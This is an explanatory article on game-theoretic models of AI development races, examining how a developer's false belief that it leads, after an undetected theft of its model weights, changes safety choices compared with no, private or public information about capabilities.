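# AI race models in which competitors are wrong about who is ahead

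## The situation: a race, a theft and what each side believes

A race model is a game, in the mathematical sense, in which competitors choose how much safety to give up to finish first. Researchers use such models to study companies and states that develop artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that a developer that fears losing will skip tests and precautions and cause a disaster that harms everyone, including its competitors. How much a developer skips depends on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is, so much of this work concerns what each side knows about the other. A less familiar case is a competitor that is sure of its position but wrong.

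Suppose a developer (the victim) has trained the best AI model in the world and believes, on good evidence, that its nearest rival (the thief) is three months behind. Some weeks ago, the thief broke into the victim's servers and copied the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model. Because the original weights are still in place, the victim has not noticed the theft and still plans as if it had a three-month lead. The thief knows that the lead is gone and that the victim has not noticed.

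In a race model, a competitor's capability is how far it would get without sacrificing any safety. The true gap, Δ, is the victim's capability minus the thief's, and D is the gap the victim believes exists. Here D is three months and Δ is close to zero. The victim has a false lead, meaning that it confidently but mistakenly believes it is further ahead than it is.

### Why the victim might not notice

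According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because an undetected theft would not be documented.

Developers do not claim they can stop the most capable attackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its February 2026 risk report that its security programme protects weights against most criminals, activists and corporate spies. The programme's scope excludes state attackers with novel techniques and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. One of the company's controls limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes copying several terabytes slower and easier to detect. The company's next report, in August, still left state attackers out of scope, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk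 Report* (2026). It also said that stealing the weights becomes comparatively attractive as developers make it harder to exploit a model through customer accounts.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Only levels 4 and 5 are meant to hold off states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the story and Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

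Figures from other industries suggest how long an intruder might stay hidden. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Espionage groups spent a median of 122 days inside a network before anyone detected them, compared with 14 days for intruders of all kinds. In 48 percent of all cases, the organisation did not find the first evidence itself. One piece of espionage software stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so a victim that discovers such an intrusion may be unable to establish how it began or how far it reached. These figures cover only the intrusions that somebody eventually found, and AI developers may monitor their model weights more closely than most firms monitor their files.

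According to Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a state that has stolen a model also has several reasons to keep quiet. Exposure would harm its diplomatic relations and lead developers to tighten their security. Public use would also give the thief away, because a developer can train a model to react to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any suspected copy. A thief that runs the copy only for its own research avoids that test.

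### How much of the lead a copy transfers

The value of a copy depends on what the thief could have had without it. Any rival can already download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that such models took to match earlier scores of the leading proprietary models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, and the best American one 177 days. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of about three months, using its own capability index. A thief with nothing better than the free models would therefore gain about three months by copying a released proprietary model. That is less than the 122 days that the typical espionage intrusion went undetected, so the victim could lose its whole lead before it had any sign of the theft.

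An unreleased model could be worth more. Banerjee considers it most valuable if it speeds up AI research. If an internal model made a developer's research five times as fast, a thief who ran a stolen copy could gain much the same speedup.

The methods behind the model transfer less well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weights, a digital file kept in one place, from the techniques and know-how used to produce them, which are spread across code, documents and researchers' heads. Access to the weights can reveal some of those techniques. Banerjee thinks it reveals little beyond the model's architecture unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, but adds that an intruder who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the methods too.

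Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief without the know-how to keep up with such improvements will fall behind again. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that legal forms of imitation, such as replicating a leader's innovations or training on its models' output, mainly help a laggard catch up, though catching up makes it easier to overtake later. A reasonable first assumption is therefore that the theft brings the thief about level with the leader but not ahead.

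### A small race

Suppose that each developer can be careful, quick or reckless. Being careful saves no time and carries no risk of disaster. Being quick saves a week but carries a 5 percent chance of disaster if the developer finishes first. Being reckless saves two months but raises that chance to 35 percent. Race models describe each option by its safety level, s, which is the probability that the developer's system causes no disaster if it wins. The three options have s values of 1, 0.95 and 0.65. Only the winner's safety counts, so the race's disaster risk is 1 minus the winner's s.

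A developer's payoff is 1 if it finishes first without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the developer's payoff is 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Enmity runs from 0 (the rival's safe victory is as good as its own) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster), so with an enmity of 0.8, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.2. If the developers are level and make the same choice, a coin toss decides who finishes first. The table gives a developer's average payoff when the two are level.

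| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is quick | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Quick | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Reckless | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

This situation is a game, which consists of a set of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The best response to a careful rival is to be quick, because saving a week is enough to finish first. The best response to a quick or reckless rival is to be reckless. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both developers to be reckless. Each developer's expected payoff is then 0.39, compared with 0.60 if both were careful.

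With a real three-month lead, the leader finishes first whatever the rival does, because recklessness saves only two months. The leader's best response is always to be careful, and the disaster risk is zero.

The victim believes it is in this second, comfortable game, so it is careful. The thief knows they are level, expects a careful opponent and chooses to be quick. It is certain to finish first, with a 5 percent chance of disaster. Each side has made its best choice given what it believes, but the pair of choices is not a Nash equilibrium of the level game, because the victim would do better by being reckless if it knew the truth.

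The thief chooses to be quick rather than reckless because it thinks the victim believes itself to be ahead. If the thief wrongly believed that the victim had discovered the theft, it would expect the victim to be reckless and would be reckless too. The risk of disaster would then rise from 5 to 35 percent, even though neither developer's capability nor the victim's own view of the race had changed.

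It matters for the same reason whether a fact is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the victim discovers the theft but keeps the discovery secret. Both developers now know that they are level, but this is not common knowledge. The thief still expects the victim to be careful, so it is quick. The victim responds by being reckless, finishes first and expects 0.65.

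A player may also be unsure which game it is in. A Bayesian equilibrium extends the Nash equilibrium to this case. Each player knows its own situation, assigns probabilities to the other's, and chooses the action with the best average result. Suppose the rival either has stolen a copy or is three months behind. If the victim puts the chance of a theft at one in ten, it stays careful, and a rival that holds a copy is quick. If the chance is seven in ten, both the victim and a thief become reckless. The victim is then reckless even when no theft has taken place, because it cannot tell whether one has.

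### Four states of knowledge

A developer can be right about a rival. A race model has public information when every developer knows everyone's capability and knows that all the others do too.

The developer can be uncertain but calibrated, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In race models, this usually takes the form of private information, where each competitor knows its own capability but has only probabilities for its rival's.

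Under no information, no competitor knows anyone's capability, including their own. In the model, they still know the true range of possible capabilities and the true probabilities within it.

Finally, a developer can be confidently wrong, meaning that it assigns most of its probability to situations other than the real one. More uncertainty would help, since a developer that considered theft possible could at least look for signs of it. A developer that gives theft a probability of zero cannot learn of it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities based on evidence, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If the thief suddenly makes fast progress, a victim that has ruled out theft will attribute the progress to good research.

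Standard models assume that players' knowledge is correct, calibrated or absent, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare these three conditions in their race model. All three assume a shared and correct prior, meaning that before anyone learns anything, all players hold the same probabilities and these are the true ones. Players can then be wrong through bad luck but not systematically. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes a correctly specified view of the environment as the field's standard assumption, and develops an alternative for players whose picture of the world may exclude the truth.

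Recent work on AI still makes this assumption. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that continually adjust their speed of development. In its main model, both firms always observe each other's capabilities. An extension hides each firm's internal progress for a fixed period before deployment, which makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. But the firms know about this delay and therefore how old their information is, whereas the victim of a secret theft doesn't know that its information is out of date.

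### Three meanings of "worse"

Whether wrong information is worse than none depends on which of three measures is used. The first is disaster risk, which concerns everybody, including people with no stake in who wins. The second is the victim's chance of winning, meaning finishing first whether or not a disaster follows. It matters to the victim and to any government that wants that developer to lead. The third is the victim's payoff, which combines the first two according to the victim's enmity. The payoff has to be calculated from the real situation, because a victim with a false lead expects a payoff of 1 when its true prospects are far worse.

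The small race shows how these measures differ. In every row below, the developers are actually level. In the absent-knowledge case, each developer thinks it is equally likely to be three months ahead, level or three months behind, and in the only equilibrium, both are quick.

| Victim's knowledge | Victim's choice | Rival's choice | Disaster risk | Victim finishes first | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
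| Correct, and common knowledge | Reckless | Reckless | 35% | 50% | 0.39 |
| Calibrated, theft one chance in ten | Careful | Quick | 5% | 0% | 0.19 |
| Absent on both sides | Quick | Quick | 5% | 50% | 0.57 |
| Confidently wrong, and the thief knows it | Careful | Quick | 5% | 0% | 0.19 |

The numbers are invented, and others would give different rankings. With these, the false lead is much safer for the world than the truth and exactly as safe as ignorance, but worse for the victim than either. The calibrated developer fares just as badly once the theft has happened, but it accepted a risk it had estimated correctly. It would also change its behaviour if thefts became common, whereas the confident developer would not.

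The victim can even have a higher payoff when its chance of winning is lower. At an enmity of 0.3, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.7 to the victim. If both sides still made the choices shown in the table, the victim would get about 0.67 from certain defeat under the false lead, but only about 0.55 from an even chance of winning the reckless race.

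## How knowing more can make a race less safe

The small race had three safety levels and invented numbers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) solved a more general race, in which developers can choose any level of safety and their capabilities vary at random. In their model, the race is safer when developers have no information about capabilities than when they have private or public information. Several later models of AI races extend this one.

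### The rules

The model draws each developer's capability independently and uniformly at random between 0 and µ. The developer then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. A developer with a capability of 0.9 that chooses s = 0.8 scores 0.1. It loses to a rival with a capability of 0.6 that chooses s = 0.4 and scores 0.2. The disaster risk in that race is 60 percent.

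Payoffs are the same as in the small race: 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 for everyone if there is a disaster.

The capability range, µ, determines how much cutting corners can help a developer win, because giving up all safety is worth one unit of capability. If µ is 0.1, a small sacrifice of safety can make up for any gap in capability. If µ is 10, two developers are more than one unit apart in about four races out of five, and the weaker one cannot win those races even if it gives up all safety and the leader gives up none.

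If a developer cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises by ε and it wins some races that it would have narrowly lost. But the races it would have won anyway end in disaster slightly more often. In equilibrium, these effects balance unless safety is already at its maximum. Turning a narrow loss into a win is worth es to the developer, because its own victory is worth s and the victory of a rival with about the same safety level is worth (1 − e)s.

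### Solving the race for two developers

With no information, a developer can base its choice only on the rules, so both choose the same s and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by ε wins the races in which the rival was ahead by less than ε, which happens with a probability of about ε/µ. The gain is therefore es × ε/µ. The loss is ε/2, because safety falls by ε in the half of races the developer would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(2e), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

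With private information, each developer can adjust its safety to its own capability, x. Suppose both use the rule s = kx for some constant k. Their scores are (1 − k)x, so the more capable developer always wins, and a developer with capability x wins with probability x/µ. If a developer cuts its safety by ε, it also beats rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher. The gain is ekx × ε/((1 − k)µ) and the loss is ε × x/µ. Setting these equal gives ek = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). The equilibrium rule is therefore s(x) = x/(1 + e), and a developer is fully careful only if its capability is at least 1 + e.

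When information is public, both developers know who is ahead and by how much. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level below s − gap, so winning is worth at most that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard is indifferent when s − gap = (1 − e)s, which gives s = gap/e. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it. If the gap is at least e, the leader can be fully careful and still win.

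The leader has no reason to take more risk than it needs to win, but it would be more careful if the laggard were not close behind. In equilibrium, the laggard therefore chooses the safety level at which it only just loses, with ties going to the leader. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the laggard chooses 0.2. The laggard's expected payoff from losing is half of 0.4, or 0.2, and it could get no more than that by winning. When enmity is below 1, there are also less safe equilibria, in which the laggard chooses a safety level so low that it would rather lose than win with it. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest equilibrium. Even then, if two developers know that neither is ahead, both give up all safety and disaster is certain.

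### How much risk each kind of knowledge brings

The disaster risk is 1 minus the winner's safety level, averaged over all the capabilities that the developers might have.

With no information, both developers always choose the same level, so the risk is 1 − µ/(2e), or zero once µ reaches 2e.

With private information, the winner is the more capable of two random developers, and its capability averages 2µ/3. The risk is therefore 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) when µ is at most 1 + e. When µ is larger, some winners are fully careful, and the risk is (1 + e)²/(3µ²).

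With public information, the risk depends on the gap between the competitors, which averages µ/3. The risk is 1 − µ/(3e) if µ is no more than e. If µ is larger than e, the risk is e/µ − e²/(3µ²), because any part of a gap beyond e adds no safety.

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
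| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In every row, risk rises more when developers learn their own capability (the move from no information to private information) than when they also learn their rival's (the move from private to public). Learning the rival's capability adds no risk in the first row, adds a little in the second, and reduces it in the third.

Learning one's own capability is harmful because weak developers respond by cutting safety more than strong ones do. This brings their scores closer to those of the strong developers, which then have to cut safety too to stay ahead. When e and µ are both 1, every developer chooses s = 0.5 under no information. Under private information, each developer sets s to half its capability, so one with the highest possible capability chooses 0.5 and all others choose less.

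In all three conditions, each of the two developers has an even chance of winning before the capabilities are drawn. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives a formula for the average payoff, which for two developers is (1 − e/2) times the probability of avoiding disaster. The condition with the lowest disaster risk therefore also has the highest average payoff. With a false lead, the safest condition may not be the best one for both developers, because the false lead raises one developer's chance of winning and lowers the other's.

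Armstrong and colleagues call their result an information hazard, a term that Bostrom defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom sets aside the harm that false information can do, and says that many forms of it are obvious. A false lead is therefore not an information hazard. Telling the victim about the theft could be one, since the information would be true and the small race was far more dangerous when both sides knew they were level.

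### What counts as knowing nothing

A developer that knows its own capability but nothing about its rival is in the private-information condition, not the no-information one.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to being ignorant of their own capability, though they acknowledged that this might seem odd. Organisations knew what resources and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approaches would work, so they could not tell how capable they were. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, treat this ignorance as a lower bound on what competitors know, since real competitors are likely to have at least some idea of how to build the technology.

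The victim of a theft has finished and tested its model, so it knows a good deal about its own capability, though it may still be unsure how far the model is from the finishing line. If it lost its false belief about the thief and gained no true one, it would be in the private-information condition or close to it. A false lead should therefore be compared mainly with private information. Wrong information looks safer in that comparison than it would against no information, because private information is riskier. In the table's three rows, the disaster risk is 67, 33 and 56 percent with private information, and 50, 0 and 0 percent with no information.

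### Why enmity changes the order

Public information is at least as dangerous as private information when enmity is 1, but it can be safer when enmity is lower. With public information, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, so halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety at any gap, up to the maximum safety level. With private information, the same change raises safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5.

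The private-information race responds less to lower enmity because lower enmity also bunches developers' scores closer together. At an enmity of 1, a developer's score is half its capability, so a safety cut of 0.01 lets it overtake rivals that are up to 0.02 more capable. At an enmity of 0.5, the score is only a third of capability, so the same cut lets it overtake rivals that are up to 0.03 more capable. Each win is worth less to the developer at the lower enmity, but a safety cut wins more races, which offsets much of the benefit.

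Knowing the gap also lets some leaders be fully careful. When enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, this happens in the quarter of races where the gap is at least 0.5. With the same values but private information, no developer is ever fully careful, because that would require a capability of 1.5.

Even at low enmity, private information becomes safer than public information again if the capability range, µ, is wide enough. At an enmity of 0.5, this happens when µ exceeds about 1.67, and when µ is 4, the disaster risk is about 5 percent with private information and 12 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a race under private information is dangerous only if the winner has low capability, which means both developers must be weak. The probability of this falls in proportion to 1/µ². Under public information, a race is dangerous if the developers' capabilities are close,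 whatever their level, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µ.

They suggest encouraging developers to share what they know about their capabilities when enmity and the capability range are both low, and to keep it secret otherwise. But they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

Enmity may be easier to change than the technology. Armstrong and colleagues propose joint projects, shared discoveries and mergers. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away part of any enormous AI profits, so they have less to compete for. In their version of the model, suppose two developers with an enmity of 0.9 each pledge to donate half the prize, and regard such donations as 20 percent as bad as a disaster. They then behave as if their enmity were 0.5. With public information and a µ of 1, the disaster risk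 falls from 63 to 42 percent.

### More than two developers

With n developers, the safety level becomes µ/(en) under no information and x/(en − e + 1) under private information. Under public information, the leader still chooses gap/e, where the gap is now its lead over the second-placed developer. This gap tends to shrink as n grows.

Adding developers usually makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is 1 and µ is 2, going from two developers to five raises the disaster risk from 0 to 60 percent with no information, from 33 to 67 percent with private information, and from 42 to 67 percent with public information.

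With private information, adding developers can lower the risk when the capability range is wide. At a µ of 10, the disaster risk is about 0.5 percent with five developers, compared with 1.3 percent with two. Each of the five is less careful, since a developer now needs a capability of 5, rather than 2, to be fully safe. But a race is dangerous only if every developer falls below the threshold, which happens in one race in 32 with five developers and one in 25 with two. The dangerous races are also milder on average with five. With public information, going from two developers to five still raises the risk, from 10 to 22 percent. Armstrong and colleagues see little practical use for the exception, because anyone who split up an existing team would have to ensure that the parts did not remember each other's capabilities.

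Other models of danger produce different results. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues describe their equilibrium as the possible end of a gradual process in which teams reduce safety little by little in response to each other. But in the model, every developer makes one final choice without seeing what its rivals do. A leader therefore cannot slow down to see whether its rival does the same, and a victim of theft cannot discover it midway through the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that such a static race cannot address whether developers can observe each other or coordinate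 over time.

In a forum discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, a reader objected that a real laboratory might work much harder on safety if its leaders came to believe their current work could threaten humanity's survival. The reader thought this cast doubt on the finding that learning one's own capability raises risk, but not on the finding about learning a rival's. The objection is serious because learning one's own capability accounts for most of the added risk in the table. In the model, the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, so a highly capable system is no more dangerous than a weak one built with the same precautions. If danger grew with capability, a developer that discovered it was strong would have a reason for caution that the model omits.

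The model also assumes that the developer with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since research always involves some luck. Under public information, it leads two evenly matched developers to give up all their safety, because each can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety. If luck also matters, a small cut only slightly improves a developer's chance of winning, and public information can become safer than private information even when enmity is high.

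Only the winner's precautions count in the model, so a careless developer that finishes second does no damage. This assumption is optimistic, particularly under public information, where the laggard gives up all safety when enmity is 1 but adds no risk because it always loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter as well, and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more it matters. The assumption is also hard to defend after a theft, because both developers then hold a powerful AI model.

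When an AI model is stolen, the race model's most important assumption is that developers share a correct prior, which here treats their capabilities as independent. Theft breaks that independence because the thief's capability now depends on the victim's. A victim that rules out theft will also greatly underestimate the probability that the two are level, so the race model must be extended to cover a victim that wrongly believes it is ahead.

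The 2013 report presents its findings as useful insights from a simple model. In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added a condition to the abstract: if the results persist in more realistic models, they point towards ways of making AI development safer.

### Adding budgets and market structure

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the static race more realistic economics. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

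In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Giving every firm more resources also brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the size of the market. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that the best policy might be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

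In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, somebody always builds the system, and no developer can do worse than the payoff of zero that a disaster brings. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also model whether the race is worth running, and they find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to Dziuda, a firm does so because its rivals are racing and a catastrophe would harm it whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

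Fudenberg and Koh still class this as a static game, because the firms make their decisions once and for all. Its main results concern the number of firms and their resources, but one of its remedies depends on what the firms know about each other. If a firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. They would have no such reason to slow down if they could not see the commitment or did not believe it.

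## When luck also decides who wins

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same payoffs and trade-off between safety and speed as Armstrong and colleagues, but let luck affect who wins. Their model is about states racing to build any dangerous military technology, including AI, and they illustrate it with races from the Cold War.

### Decisiveness

A developer's score is still its capability minus its safety level, but a higher score now only improves its chance of winning. If its score exceeds its rival's by d, it wins with probability

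P = 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores are equal. The number m is the race's decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A developer whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60 percent of the time when m is 2, 73 percent when m is 5 and 88 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the higher-scoring developer's chance of winning approaches 1, and the model approaches the 2013 model.

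Low decisiveness is different from having no information. Two developers may know exactly how capable each of them is and still be unsure who will finish first, because research involves luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a further version of an existing one. An earlier draft of their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applies this to AI. If training larger models with known methods is enough, whoever has more computing power will probably win. If nobody knows which algorithms are needed, a small lead gives little advantage. The draft concludes that random, sudden progress may be safer than steady progress, because it gives developers less reason to take risks. It adds that developers in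 the model know which precautions work, but that a more unpredictable race might make safety research less predictable too.

### How much safety a developer chooses

Suppose a developer, i, cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε and its chance of winning, Pᵢ, rises by about m × Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) × ε. Each defeat that it turns into a victory is worth sᵢ − (1 − e)sⱼ, where sⱼ is the rival's safety level. Against this, the victories it would have had anyway become less safe, which costs it Pᵢ × ε. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the best response:

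sᵢ = (1 − e)sⱼ + 1/(m(1 − Pᵢ)),

or full safety if that exceeds 1.

Because of the second term, a developer chooses more safety the more confident it is of winning. Cutting safety could spoil the many races that a likely winner would have won anyway, and would turn few losses into wins. At an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 5, a developer chooses a safety level of 0.25 if its chance of winning is 20 percent, 0.4 if it is 50 percent, and 1 if it is 80 percent.

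The first term reflects the value of losing to a careful rival. When enmity is below 1, a developer still gets some value from a rival's safe victory, so the more precautions the rival takes, the less the developer gains by overtaking it. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that democracies mind more than autocracies. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because the autocracy is less careful.

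Each developer's chance of winning depends on both safety levels, so the two best responses have to be solved together. This is easy when neither developer is ahead and both know it. Each then has an even chance of winning and chooses a safety level of 2/(em), where e is enmity and m is decisiveness, or full safety if m is no more than 2/e. With an enmity of 1, they choose full safety at a decisiveness of 2 and accept an 80 percent risk of disaster at a decisiveness of 10. In the 2013 model, which leaves out luck, the same two developers give up all safety.

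Decisiveness, m, also determines how much enmity it takes for evenly matched developers to start cutting corners. They do so once enmity exceeds 2/m, which is 0.5 when m is 4 and 0.2 when m is 10.

### When both developers know the gap

With public information, the newer model has exactly one equilibrium for any decisiveness m above zero. Armstrong and colleagues found several equilibria in their model and chose the safest. As m grows, the newer model's equilibrium approaches the one they chose, which gives their choice some support.

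The next table applies the best response to developers with an enmity of 1. It gives the disaster risk for three gaps in capability.

| Decisiveness (m) | Level | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 47% | 17% |
| 10 | 80% | 58% | 18% |
| No luck | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Luck makes an evenly matched race much safer, but it can make a lopsided race more dangerous. With a gap of 1 and no luck, the leader is fully careful and always wins. With the same gap and a decisiveness of 10, the leader's safety level is 0.90 and the laggard's is 0.11. The laggard then wins about one race in nine, and most of those wins end in disaster.

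The middle column shows that risk need not rise steadily with decisiveness. At a gap of 0.5, risk is higher at a decisiveness of 10 than with no luck, because at 10 a careless laggard still wins a fifth of the races. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern when they average over all gaps. Under public information, risk climbs steeply with decisiveness and then falls slightly once m passes about 20. So their formal result for public information is only that a race with no luck is riskier than one that luck almost entirely decides. For no information and private information, they state that risk rises with decisiveness whenever it is above zero.

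### Which kind of knowledge is safest

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is never riskier when developers have no information about capabilities than when each knows only its own. A developer that does not know its own capability is as likely to be behind as ahead, so it cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only endanger a win it would have had anyway.

Luck strengthens this effect. The no-information safety level is the 2013 value, µ/(2e), divided by the probability that a random capability still lies between 0 and µ after luck is added. More luck lowers that probability and so raises the safety level. With a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the disaster risk is zero until decisiveness reaches about 4.8. It then rises to 11 percent at a decisiveness of 10 and 20 percent with no luck.

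The draft by Emery and colleagues claims that no information is also at least as safe as public information. It supports this by plotting the difference between the two at extreme values of enmity and the capability range, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

The comparison between private and public information is less clear, because telling developers about each other can lower or raise risk. If they learn that the gap is wide, the leader has less need to cut safety, but if they learn that it is narrow, both cut safety sharply. In the table, at a decisiveness of 5, the risk is 17 percent for developers that discover a gap of 1 and 60 percent for developers that discover they are level. At a decisiveness of 2, discovering a wide gap has no such benefit, because level developers are already fully careful and only a laggard takes any risk.

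According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the harmful effect dominates only when decisiveness is high. In their main figure, which uses a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the disaster risk curves for private and public information cross at a decisiveness of about 6. The draft puts the risk at a decisiveness of 4 at 36 percent with private information and 31 percent with public information. At a decisiveness of 7, the risk is 45 percent with private information and 47 percent with public information.

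They explain the crossing by how quickly the temptation to cut corners fades as luck increases. When two developers know they are level, a small safety cut raises a developer's chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut, so halving decisiveness halves the temptation. A developer with private information faces a range of possible rivals, most of them not close to its own level, so halving decisiveness reduces its temptation less.

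This result needs caution, because the draft's formula for private information fails a simple check. If the capability range shrinks to almost nothing, everyone knows that all capabilities are almost the same, so the three kinds of knowledge should lead to the same behaviour. At an enmity of 1, the best response and the formula for no information both give a safety level of 2/m, but the formula for private information gives about 1.39/m. The proof appears to wrongly let a rival's safety level depend on its capability after luck has been added, which the rival could not know when it chose that level.

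The mistake makes private information look more dangerous than it is. For the race in the figure, at a decisiveness of 4, solving the best responses numerically gives a risk of roughly 23 percent with private information, not 36 percent. This is still lower than the 31 percent with public information. Luck may therefore not make public information safer when enmity is high, though public information can still be safer when enmity is low, as in the 2013 model.

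Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness about capabilities in the early stages of research, when decisiveness is low, and secrecy near the end. The case for early openness depends partly on the faulty formula, but the case for later secrecy does not, at least between bitter rivals with a wide capability range. The correction also doesn't affect their warning about hype, which is that developers who overestimate how surely a small lead brings victory will cut corners for an advantage that is not there.

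The article also contains an error in its condition for races without luck. It says that public information is riskier than private information if µ is greater than ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e). The cube should be a square. The 2013 risk formulas show that, for a µ of at least 1 + e, public information is riskier when

µ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

At an enmity of 0.5, this gives a tipping point of about 1.67, the same as before, whereas the printed version gives 2.42. At an enmity of 1, the printed version implies that public information is riskier only when µ is above 3, but it is already riskier at a µ of 2.

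For enmities above about 0.62, the tipping point lies below 1 + e, where a different formula for private information applies. At an enmity of 0.9, the tipping point is 1.44. The main figure uses this value, so it compares two conditions that are equally dangerous without luck, a tie marked by a label in the August 2023 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Any difference between the conditions in the figure therefore comes from luck.

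### When the loser's precautions count too

In the model so far, the loser is harmless. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by giving the winner's safety level a weight of γ (gamma) in overall safety and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. Only the winner's safety level matters when γ is 1, and both matter equally when γ is 0.5.

In their draft, Emery and colleagues suggest when each case might apply to AI. If one developer suddenly discovers a much better algorithm while its rivals' systems are still fairly harmless, γ is close to 1. If progress is gradual, the winner's rivals also have powerful systems by the time it wins, and γ is closer to 0.5. A theft also moves γ towards 0.5.

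With no information, the safety level is proportional to 1 − e(1 − γ). For the race in the main figure, with a decisiveness of 10, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the safety level from 0.89 to 0.49 and raises the disaster risk from 11 to 51 percent. At a decisiveness of 5, luck makes the race almost safe when γ is 1, with a disaster risk of about 1 percent, but the risk rises to 46 percent when γ is 0.5.

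There are two reasons for this. When a developer wins, it now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, but they slow it down as much as before, so it takes fewer of them. Economists call this a public-good problem, and it also explains why countries do too little to limit carbon emissions. The loser is also usually the weaker and less careful developer, and its carelessness now adds to the risk. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, risk rises under public information too as the loser's share grows from zero to a half.

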